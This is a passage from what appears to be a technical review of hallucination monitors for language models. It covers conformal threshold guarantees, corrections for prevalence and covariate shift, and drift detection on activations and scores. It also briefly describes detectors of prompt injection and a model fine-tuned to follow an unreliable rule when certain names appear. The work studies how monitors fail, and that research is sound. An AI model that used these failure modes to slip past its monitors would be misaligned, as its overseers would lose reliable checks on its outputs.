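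Yeats and colleagues' solution compares each answer with altered copies of itself, so it needs no subject average. For the answer "4 × 3 is 12", the system also scores copies with results such as 13, 9 and 15. It then applies the formula above, taking m and d from the altered copies. Only a correct answer should score lower than its altered copies. In the experiment, with six copies per answer, the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors across all subjects rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The AUROC of an attention-based measure rose from 0.55 to 0.89.

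Removing subject differences probably doesn't explain the whole gain. For the same small errors, the original hidden score had an AUROC of only 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting. Putting these three rankings on one scale would be unlikely to produce 0.96, so the comparison with nearby numbers probably adds information too.

The test also suits the method unusually well, because Yeats and colleagues made wrong answers by adding a number to the correct one and made the altered copies in much the same way. If the answer is 11 instead of 12, one of its altered copies will contain 12. Real errors may be further from the truth, and some kinds of answer, such as a legal argument, have no obvious equivalent of adding one. The method also requires the system to find the exact words to alter and run the model on every copy. It is promising for checking dates and quantities,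 but it hasn't been shown to put scores for long answers on a common scale.

### Correcting for a changed hallucination rate

If only the hallucination rate has changed, a team can correct calibrated scores with arithmetic. The correction uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is hallucinated are:

odds = L × r/(1 − r)

L is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more common the answer's score is among hallucinated answers than among correct ones. If activations within each class look the same as before, L stays the same and only the second factor changes. With an old rate r and a new rate r′, the corrected odds are therefore:

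new odds = old odds × [r′/(1 − r′)] / [r/(1 − r)]

If a monitor was calibrated when 30% of answers were hallucinated, an answer that scores 0.5 has odds of 1 of being hallucinated. If the rate falls to 3%, those odds become (0.03/0.97)/(0.30/0.70), or about 0.072, which is a probability of 0.072/1.072, or about 0.07. To keep withholding only answers with at least a 50% chance of being hallucinated, a gate would need to raise its threshold on the old scale from 0.5 to about 0.93.

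The correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. It matters only for decisions based on probability or precision. An operator who just wants a 10% false-positive rate can keep the old threshold, because recall and the false-positive rate don't change when only the hallucination rate changes.

*The Null Token Knows* (2026), on hallucinations in speech recognition and translation, writes the correction as a constant added to the log odds. It says the correction is exact under two conditions: the original scores must be calibrated, and each class must look the same as before. Raw probe scores are often uncalibrated. Improvements to a model can break the second condition, because they tend to remove the easy errors first and leave ones that look more like correct answers.

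Operators can estimate the new rate by labelling a random sample of recent answers. Without labels, they can use the alarm-count method described earlier or expectation–maximisation (EM). EM starts with the old rate, corrects the recent scores, and takes their average as the new estimate. It then repeats these steps until the estimate settles.

EM can't make up for poorly calibrated scores. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested EM on text classifiers and found that, on a hate-speech dataset, EM alone reduced one classifier's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating the scores on labelled data before applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels, even though the test was about a change in rate.

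Knowing the true rate isn't always enough either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies the same correction when a system has to choose between a model's own answer and one from a supplied document. On the ClashEval dataset, where the share of correct documents differed from the share assumed in training, calibration error remained high even when the correction used the true share. The paper attributes this to a change within the classes. Calibration error with a Qwen model was only 0.029 on the GRACE dataset, but the share there matched the one assumed in training, so the scores needed no correction.

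*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) found similar errors in a predictor that estimates partway through a coding task whether an AI agent will succeed. The predictor has separate outputs for success and failure, and Cao applied it to agents it hadn't trained on. After Cao corrected for the agents' true success rates, the remaining errors for any two agents typically differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But predictions of success for gpt-5-mini were still off by a median of 14 percentage points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 11. The predictor doesn't read activations, but a hallucination monitor on a new model could have the same problem, and its operator would need labelled answers from that model to notice it.

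## Statistical guarantees and the assumptions they need

A monitor's threshold is usually chosen using a few hundred labelled answers, and it may perform well on them partly by chance. *Conformal* methods account for this chance and bound how often the monitor lets errors through. The bound holds for any monitor, as long as new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Researchers have tried to relax that condition by reweighting the labelled answers, adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives, and letting the system refuse to certify any threshold.

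### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the expected value of any loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. For a gate, the loss can be 1 when it releases a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise, since making the gate stricter never increases this loss.

The operator picks a target α, say 5%, and collects a calibration set of n labelled answers. For each candidate threshold t, let k(t) be the number of hallucinated calibration answers that the gate would release. The method picks the most lenient threshold for which:

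(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator is the finite-sample term, which counts the next, still-unlabelled answer as a released hallucination. With 1,000 calibration answers and a 5% target, the gate may release at most 49 hallucinated answers, where a plain average would allow 50. With 100 calibration answers the limit is 4 instead of 5, and with fewer than 19 calibration answers the gate has to withhold everything.

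The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration answers and the new answer is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose someone knew the labels of all n + 1 answers and chose the most lenient threshold at which at most a share α of them were released hallucinations. An answer picked at random from the n + 1 would then have an expected loss of at most α, and under exchangeability the new answer is such a random pick. In practice the new label is unknown, so the method counts the new answer as a released hallucination, which can only make the threshold stricter. A stricter threshold never releases more hallucinations, so the bound still holds. This last step relies on the loss never increasing as the threshold gets stricter, but *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic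 Losses* (2026) shows that a more general property, stability, is enough.

The monitor also has to stay fixed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) specifies that exchangeability must hold given the data that trained any model involved in the loss. A team therefore can't calibrate on the answers that trained its probe, because the probe has already fitted them and would probably catch a larger share of the errors in them than in new answers.

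### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound applies to an average over possible calibration sets as well as new answers (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so a team with an unlucky calibration set can exceed its target for as long as it keeps that threshold. The average also covers all topics and users. If 90% of questions are trivia and the other 10% are legal, a gate that releases hallucinations on 2% of the trivia questions can release them on 32% of the legal questions and still meet a 5% target overall.

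*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) aims for a guarantee on each individual prompt. The system generates many answers to the same prompt, checks each one, and releases the next answer only if the checks show that the error rate is low enough. Under the bound Mohandas uses, certifying an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence takes about 260 samples, even if every sample passes. The method also needs a dependable check of each sample, and an operator with such a check could apply it directly to the answer the user receives.

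An error rate can be measured over all answers or only over released ones. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 answers and releases 100, of which 50 are wrong. Released errors make up 5% of all answers, so the gate meets a 5% target on the first measure, but half of the answers users see are wrong. The error rate among released answers is usually more useful, and it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. One way to control it is to assign a loss of 0 to each withheld answer, −α to each correct released answer, and 1 − α to each wrong one. The average loss is at or below zero exactly when at most a share α of the released answers are wrong. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control to losses that can move in both directions, provided the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

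The proof treats the new answer as a random pick from the n + 1 answers, and this assumption fails under distribution shift. Suppose 10% of the calibration answers were hallucinated and the gate released half of those, which just about meets a 5% target. If the hallucination rate rises to 30% and the gate still releases half of the hallucinations, 15% of all answers are released hallucinations. If the monitor also drops to chance and flags 10% of answers whether or not they are hallucinated, the figure is 27%. A larger calibration set from the old setting wouldn't help in either case.

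### Reweighting old answers

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can give more influence to calibration answers that resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by the *density ratio*:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old and p_new measure how common an input x is in the old and new data. If medical questions were 5% of the calibration set and are 50% of the new traffic, each gets a weight of 10. For a gate, the threshold rule becomes:

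[Σ wᵢLᵢ(t) + w_new] / [Σ wᵢ + w_new] ≤ α

Lᵢ(t) is the loss on calibration answer i at threshold t, and w_new is the new answer's weight. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also includes this weight in its formulas. Because w_new depends on the new answer, the threshold can differ from one answer to the next.

This method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that inputs become more or less common but the probability of a hallucination on any given input stays the same. Updating the model can break the assumption, because the same prompt may now get a different answer.

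Uneven weights also waste data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 950 of 1,000 calibration answers have a weight of 0.1 and the other 50 have a weight of 10. The weights add up to 595 and their squares to 5,009.5, so the effective sample size is 595² / 5,009.5, or about 71. The 50 heavily weighted answers carry 84% of the total weight. When a new answer also has a weight of 10, a 5% target lets the gate release at most two hallucinations among the 50, so a single labelling mistake could move the threshold. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same problem for weighted methods generally, which lose some reliability because they have less data to work with.

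Weighting fails when a kind of input never appears in the calibration set, because no weight can make the old answers represent it. Teams also rarely know the density ratio and usually estimate it, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This can be a problem for monitors that read activations. Dubanowska and colleagues' classifier recognised one RAGTruth task perfectly from activations, and if old and new traffic separate that cleanly, nearly every old answer gets a weight close to zero. Estimating the ratio from the monitor's score alone would give more overlap between old and new data, but a given score would have to correspond to the same probability of hallucination in both settings, which is often untrue after a shift.

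*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas et al., 2024) lets the operator weight calibration data by its relevance to the new example, such as by giving recent answers more weight when the data drift. The resulting bound is tighter when the operator chooses the weights well.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take another approach and correct the method whenever it turns out to be wrong. Applied to a gate, this replaces the fixed target α in the threshold rule with a working target αₜ, which changes after every answer:

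αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the gate released a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a released hallucination lowers the working target by 0.95 percentage points, and any other outcome raises it by 0.05 percentage points. Offsetting one released hallucination therefore takes 19 answers without one.

As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, the long-run result makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. If the gate withholds everything whenever the working target reaches zero, adding up the updates shows that the share of released hallucinations after T answers is at most:

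α + (α₁ + γ) / (γT)

With a starting target α₁ of 5%, this gives 11% after 100 answers and 5.6% after 1,000, however the traffic changes. The result covers only an average over time, so a month with a good average can still include a bad day. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.

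The update requires feedback on whether each released answer was correct, preferably before the next one arrives, and this is difficult to get for hallucination monitors. If fact-checkers take a day, the threshold is a day out of date. If the system relies on complaints and users notice only half of the hallucinations, it will hold the reported hallucination rate near 5% while the true rate settles near 10%.

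Even perfect feedback doesn't control the error rate among released answers. If a shift made every answer wrong, the gate would still release about one answer in 20 over the long run, and all of those would be wrong.

### The least a gate must withhold

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets the target on released answers directly and works out how much a gate must withhold to meet it. Let μ be the average loss if the system released everything, M the largest possible loss on one answer, and p the share of answers released. If released answers have an average loss of at most α, then:

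μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the minimum abstention rate:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

If 30% of answers are hallucinated, the target is 10% and the maximum loss is 1, the gate must withhold at least 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, a perfect monitor would withhold 222 of the 300 hallucinated ones and release 778 answers, 78 of them hallucinated.

This floor applies to every detector, including probes, because the derivation doesn't depend on the score. Real monitors have to withhold more. The monitor from the earlier examples, with 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, would have to withhold about 34% of answers if its scores form two bell curves of equal width. A monitor that performs at chance would have to withhold everything, since 30% of any group it released would be wrong. The floor only rules out meeting the target while withholding fewer answers, although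 Kotte calls it an impossibility result.

Finding a threshold that meets the target also takes data. Kotte tests thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient and adds a safety margin to the error rate observed at each one. The simplest margin is:

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

Here n is the number of calibration answers that the gate would release, and δ is the accepted chance of certifying a bad threshold, which Kotte sets to 10%. With 1,000 released answers the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying a 10% target requires an observed error rate of at most 6.1%. With fewer than 150 released answers, this method can't certify that target even if all of them are correct.

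Kotte applied this method and two more refined ones to six models on question answering, multiple-choice tests, and extracting names or structured data from text. All the scores, such as token probabilities and agreement among ten sampled answers, were computed from the models' outputs. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the simplest method certified a threshold in 51 and the best in 80. In the main run, no certified threshold exceeded its target on held-out data from the same dataset, but the methods seldom certified a threshold for targets of 20% or less.

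### What happened when the dataset changed

Kotte then moved thresholds from news articles to social media, from news articles to Wikipedia, and from trivia to questions typed into Google. With four to six models per dataset pair, this gave 16 transfers. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of them, and in the other two the gate released almost no answers.

These tests were severe because average loss on the new datasets was 40% to 84%. Even a perfect monitor would have had to withhold between 33% and 82% of answers. Kotte also reports that almost no configurations for these tasks could be certified at 10% on matching data, so many of the thresholds probably had no valid guarantee even before the shift. The experiment shows how badly a threshold can fail after a large shift, but not how often a shift breaks a valid guarantee.

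Adaptive conformal inference also missed the target in 14 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. However, the published update seems to move the gate's threshold in the wrong direction. Kotte's gate releases answers with reliability scores above the threshold, and the formula lowers the threshold after errors, making the gate more lenient. Consistent with this reading, the gate withheld 10% or less of the answers in half of the runs, although average loss without a gate was 45% to 75%. Larger steps also made it withhold less on average. A corrected update would probably withhold far more, but it could still miss this target because it controls released errors as a share of all answers.

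Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives feedback on whether every answer was correct, including the ones it withheld. For each threshold, it keeps a running statistical test of whether the error rate among answers passing that threshold is below the target, and it releases answers only when the evidence is strong enough. It certifies the error rate among released answers with 90% confidence. The abstract's "certifies 0/16" means that there were no violations on the 16 transfers. The monitor may have achieved this largely by withholding answers. Its reported release rates of 65% to 97% come from easier data, where the task was to extract structured records at a 10% error target or names from news at a 40% target.

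Labelling every answer is a demanding requirement, because a service that can check them all promptly has less need of a monitor. Kotte also proves that, under arbitrary shift, no gate that releases any answers can have this guarantee if only the released answers are labelled. Once a gate starts withholding answers, it gets no labels to show whether they have improved.

### Refusing to certify

A gate can avoid all errors by withholding every answer, so *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the gate to answer a minimum share of the new traffic. If the method can't guarantee both the error limit and the minimum share, it certifies no threshold. It uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting to measure how many questions the gate would answer, and reweighted labelled answers from the old setting to estimate the gate's error rate.

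Liu and colleagues assume covariate shift and a known upper limit on the density ratio. They prove that under these assumptions alone, no valid method can reliably certify every case in which both promises are achievable, however much data a team has. Their practical version therefore also assumes that the team can sort inputs into groups in advance, with a constant density ratio within each group.

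Having to estimate the ratios greatly reduces how often the method can certify a threshold. In 1,024 synthetic settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with the exact ratios and in only 8 with estimated ones. It made no false certifications in either case. A naive method without a guarantee certified a threshold in every setting, but in 662 of them its thresholds failed significantly more often than allowed.

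On real data, Liu and colleagues tested a shift from SQuAD's Wikipedia questions to questions about news articles, requiring at most 10% errors and answers to at least 60% of questions. The method certified no threshold in any of the 2,000 trials, which were split between Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels examined afterwards suggest this was right, because at a 10% error rate the gate could have answered only about 5% of questions with Llama and 21% with DeepSeek. The naive method certified a threshold in 99.9% of the Llama trials, and 27.8% of the answers it released were wrong. But a method that never certifies a threshold would have produced the same result on real data, so the evidence that this one can be useful comes from the synthetic settings.

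*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how certified thresholds perform on shifts they weren't built for. Its models choose from a fixed list of options, which is easier to monitor than free text. The researchers trained an error score on the original tasks and two shifted datasets, then certified its threshold on separate data from the same sources. On other shifts, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a score based on the highest option probability. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so these are only measured rates. Using hidden states to choose between thresholds made little difference. The researchers deliberately left distance from familiar data out of the error score, and that distance predicted errors on some shifts but not on others.

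| Method | Score | What it controls | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotte, fixed threshold | Output-based | Errors among released answers | Same distribution as before |
| Kotte, full-feedback monitor | Output-based | Errors among released answers | Labels for every answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard uncertainty scores | Errors among released answers and the share answered | Unlabelled inputs that overlap with the old data |
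| Saeed and colleagues | Learned from option probabilities and related output signals | Errors among released answers, in known settings | Labelled examples from each setting |
| Mohandas | Checks on repeated samples | Errors on one prompt | A check of every sample |

None of these results used a hallucination probe's score. The guarantees hold for any fixed score, so they would also apply to a probe's. A probe that ranked answers better than token probabilities do would let a gate withhold fewer answers. No one has tested whether that advantage would hold under the dataset changes in these studies.

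## Detecting that inputs have moved away from the test data

Labels for recent answers are slow and expensive to collect, but an operator always has the recent inputs and the activations they produce. Comparing these with the data used to test the monitor can reveal a shift before anyone knows which answers were wrong. An operator can check a single input to decide whether to trust the monitor's score on the resulting answer, or check a batch of traffic to decide whether to retest the monitor. These checks often detect unfamiliar data well, but they predict much less reliably whether the monitor will fail on it.

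### Checking a single input

The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*. It measures how far an activation vector lies from the average of the familiar data, relative to how much that data varies in each direction. In squared form it is:

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the familiar vectors. Suppose the familiar vectors have two independent entries with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the squared distance defined here is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, because (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four.

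In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to models that summarise or translate text. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens and compared the result with training data. For a summariser trained on BBC news, the distance distinguished chat conversations from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a larger distance than a familiar one. CNN and Daily Mail articles were harder to distinguish, with an AUROC of 0.651. Subtracting each text's distance to a broad sample of web pages raised that figure to 0.828, because it discounts features that are common on the web but rare in BBC news.

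*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging over token vectors can hide unfamiliar text. Two tokens at (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average as two tokens at (1, 1), so a distance computed from the average is the same for both pairs.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that familiar data form a single cluster. If a monitor's training data were half medical and half legal, their average might lie in a region that contains neither. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail for harmful prompts, reduces this problem by using the distance to the average safe prompt or the average unsafe prompt, whichever is smaller. A *nearest-neighbour distance* avoids averages by comparing a new vector with the closest stored vectors. Saeed and colleagues compute it from hidden states over the input text alone, so that changing the answer options doesn't register as drift.

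EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested both kinds of distance on a more recent model, Mistral 7B. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer accurately when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy questions answered accurately, then tested whether the detectors could identify the unreliable behaviour on hard questions with new names. Over ten datasets, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.87. The *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded the space is around a vector with how crowded it is around the vector's neighbours, averaged 0.85. A method that could also use statistics from the whole test batch reached 0.94.

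Scores varied widely around the averages. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on most datasets but did poorly on three. In one of the three, a science dataset, the right answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so even normal test questions may have looked unfamiliar.

The distance also worked about equally well whether the unreliable rule gave the same answer as the accurate behaviour (0.866) or a different one (0.856), so it was detecting a different way of answering rather than a wrong answer.

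Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such mismatches are unavoidable when a system uses features learned for another purpose to measure how familiar an input is. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. AUROC was 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. In larger image models, computing the distance along only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing them required examples of the new data, and the directions that helped with one shift made others harder to detect. A language model's activations contain information about far more subjects, so irrelevant features may be a bigger problem there than missing ones.

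A probe's score can be unaffected by most of what the distance measures. In the two-entry example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives (0, 2) the same score as the average vector, even though the two are far apart. That change might be harmless to the monitor, or it might come with a kind of error that the probe can't detect, and the distance is the same in both cases.

### Checking a batch of traffic

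A batch check can detect changes that are too small to notice in any one input. A *two-sample test* asks whether two batches plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the monitor's score:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_old(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and D is the largest gap between F for old scores and F for recent ones. If 90% of old scores but only 75% of recent ones are at or below 0.8, D is at least 0.15. Tracking a monitor's scores over time this way takes little compute.

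In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied this test to four safety classifiers and five types of shift. Leong set the alarm level by running the test on 50 streams with no shift. The test then detected 86.8% of the shifts without raising an alarm on a matching unshifted stream. With a window of 100 inputs, the alarm came about 40 inputs after the shift on average. But the shifted streams contained mostly harmful prompts and the reference data contained harmless ones, so a working classifier's scores should have changed. The experiment therefore measures how well the test detects a new mix of prompts, not a loss of accuracy. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the test on representative data.

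A change in a hallucination monitor's scores is ambiguous, since alarms can fall because the model hallucinates less or because the monitor misses more of its hallucinations.

Activations can also change without affecting the distribution of scores. *Maximum mean discrepancy* tests the whole vectors, using a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

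If the batches come from the same distribution, an old vector and a new one are on average as similar as two vectors from the same batch, so the total is close to zero. To find out how large the total can get by chance, an operator can repeatedly shuffle familiar vectors into two groups and recompute it.

Another option is a *domain classifier*, trained to tell old inputs from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out inputs means the classifier can't separate them. With activations, the AUROC can easily reach 1.0, at which point it is the same for moderate and severe shifts. Leong found that a logistic regression separated old and new inputs perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers, which also made density-ratio weighting useless.

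Larger batches make tests more sensitive, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found with aerial and satellite images. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on two batches of 100 scores, the gap between their cumulative distributions must be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 10,000 scores in each batch, a gap of 0.02 is enough. A busy service could therefore get frequent alarms about differences too small to matter.

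Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If an operator runs one test a day at the 5% level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Saeed and colleagues account for this by setting alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift ever raise an alarm. One of their tests, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time, which helps it detect gradual drift.

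### Does a larger shift mean a worse monitor?

Using drift as a warning of failure assumes that monitors fail when inputs shift and work when inputs don't, but there are clear exceptions in both directions. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict coding errors on one programming benchmark and tested them on another. The probes still performed well above chance, and occasionally did better than probes trained on the new benchmark. These results are for the best probe in each transfer, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

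| Inputs | Monitor | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Works | Trivia classifiers on held-out trivia, AUROC 0.861 | Vaddi and Vaddi |
| Moved | Works | Code-error probes on another programming benchmark, well above chance | *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* |
| Moved | Fails | Hallucination probe moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD, AUROC down from 0.795 to 0.514 | Dubanowska and colleagues |
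| Similar | Fails | Harmful-prompt probe after a model update, false-positive rate up from 1.01% to 15.12% | Shire and Kim |

A sensitive test on the prompts would probably raise an alarm for the code probes, even though they still worked, and miss the model update. Testing the scores as well would probably catch the update, because many more harmless prompts scored above the threshold after it. Some failures change neither the prompts nor the scores. For example, a model may correctly name a country's prime minister, and an election may then change the right answer. The prompt, the model's answer, the activations and the monitor's score can all stay the same, even though the answer is now false.

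The size of a shift in inputs may not indicate how much it harms a detector. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on detectors of prompt injection, in which untrusted text contains instructions meant to hijack a language model. A domain classifier separated the original attacks from each of three new sets almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00), although the detectors still worked well on one of those sets. The measured shift therefore didn't show which sets harmed the detectors most. A finer measure might, since this one was near its maximum for all three sets.

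Ren and colleagues used distances that did vary by degree, with mixed results. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets, then compared the ratings with several scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between quality and the summary's relative distance was only 0.053 on BBC articles, but 0.385 with all four datasets pooled. The distance mostly separated datasets that the model summarised well from those it summarised badly, much as a rule based on task type did on RAGTruth. This could help an operator decide whether to use a summariser on a new source, but not which summaries to withhold.

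Another of their results supports using distance as a warning. *Perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the model's own text is under its predictions, can serve as a simple quality monitor. Its correlation with human ratings (τ) was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat conversations, and generally weakened as distance grew. The individual figures are uncertain because each dataset had only 100 summaries. However, Saeed and colleagues found that distance predicted errors on some shifts but not others.

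A measure based on the probe itself predicts failure much better, but it needs labels. It compares the old probe's weights u with the weights v of a probe trained on the new data:

similarity = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Because Σ is the covariance of the new activations, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes is the correlation between their raw scores on the new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), it explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports at least 93% across three models and 24 datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%.

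Part of this success is guaranteed, because if the new probe separates right from wrong answers well, any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must do so too. An operator with enough labels to train the new probe could also measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The result is more useful as an explanation of why probes transfer. A probe transfers when the direction it uses still separates right from wrong answers, which distance from the training data doesn't measure.

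Some alarms are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which samples varied predictions for each input and measures how much they can disagree. The paper proves that D3M detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. An operator without labels would have trouble checking those assumptions.

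### Estimating accuracy without new labels

If a monitor's scores are calibrated probabilities, an operator can estimate its precision by averaging the scores of flagged answers. Three flagged answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give an estimate of 80%. But a shift can break the calibration and make the estimate unreliable. A probe that now does no better than chance would appear just as precise if it still gave high scores.

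*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recreates the shift on old data with known labels. The models it tests make predictions from tables, such as whether a subscriber to a music service will cancel. A drop in recorded listening could mean that subscribers are listening less, or that a database fault has replaced their activity with zeros. The data may look the same in both cases, but the effect on accuracy can be very different.

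The table shows the average error of two existing methods for estimating the model's F1 in this setting. Importance weighting, the density-ratio method described earlier, assumes that the chance of cancelling for a given record hasn't changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and assumes that the recorded values changed but the outcomes didn't.

| What changed | Assuming F1 stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
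|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption held. Otherwise, it was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues' own method recreates any known faults in the old data, for example by deleting the same fields at the same rate. It then reweights the old records to match the new population, using only fields the faults didn't affect, and scores the model against the old labels. On twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, its average F1 error was 0.026, against 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. These tests assumed that engineers had already identified every simulated fault. In a twelve-week example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that coincided with a near doubling of the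 cancellation rate. No simulated fault had caused the fall, and the reweighting didn't reproduce it.

This approach is harder to use for hallucinations. If a document search starts returning truncated pages, a team could truncate the pages for its old questions and rerun the model, but the new answers would need new labels because what the model is given affects whether it hallucinates. Cancellation labels don't have this problem, since a subscriber's decision to cancel doesn't depend on what the database recorded. The old hallucination labels remain valid if the fault affects only the monitor, such as an error in how it stores activations.

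### What a drift alarm justifies

A drift alarm on a batch is a good reason to label a sample of recent answers, including some that the monitor passed. The labels can show whether the monitor still works and, if not, whether its threshold or its ranking has failed.

An alarm on a single input can justify sending that input to another check. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a system that sends unfamiliar recordings for review, with the alarm set at the 95th percentile of distances within the training data. The paper reports high alert rates on unfamiliar datasets and describes this caution as suitable for forensic work, where an unreliable decision does more harm than an extra review. A hallucination monitor with the same rule would send roughly 5% of familiar answers to the slower check, and possibly far more after a shift, which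 the check may not have the capacity to handle. The paper also counts recordings that the system accepted but misclassified. For a hallucination monitor, these would be familiar-looking answers that it scored wrongly, and a distance check would not catch them.

Suspending a gate needs stronger evidence, because if the monitor still works, the suspension lets through some hallucinations it would have stopped. An alarm is stronger evidence when it follows a change known to break probes, such as fine-tuning the monitored model. If withholding correct answers could do serious harm, an operator may reasonably suspend the gate while collecting labels. The monitor can still score answers and send suspicious ones to the slower check instead of withholding them itself. The operator also needs to label some answers when there is no alarm, because a change like the election does not alter the inputs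 or scores.

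## Experiments combining probes with uncertainty measured from outputs

A distance check can't catch the probe's mistakes on answers that resemble its training data. A second detector might catch them if it makes different mistakes. Output-based uncertainty is the usual choice because it needs no labelled errors to produce a score. Combining the two usually beats the probe alone on similar data, but few studies test the combination on data that differs from the training set. Both methods also have trouble detecting errors that a model makes with high certainty.

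### Token entropy and semantic entropy

*Token entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for two equally likely tokens. Entropy can be computed from a single answer, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For example, a model might split its probability between starting with "Hartford" and starting with "The capital" when both lead to the same answer.

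*Semantic entropy*, one of the scores that Obeso and colleagues compared with their probes, avoids this by comparing meanings. The system samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. If n_k of the N answers fall in group k, then:

SE = −Σ (n_k/N) ln(n_k/N)

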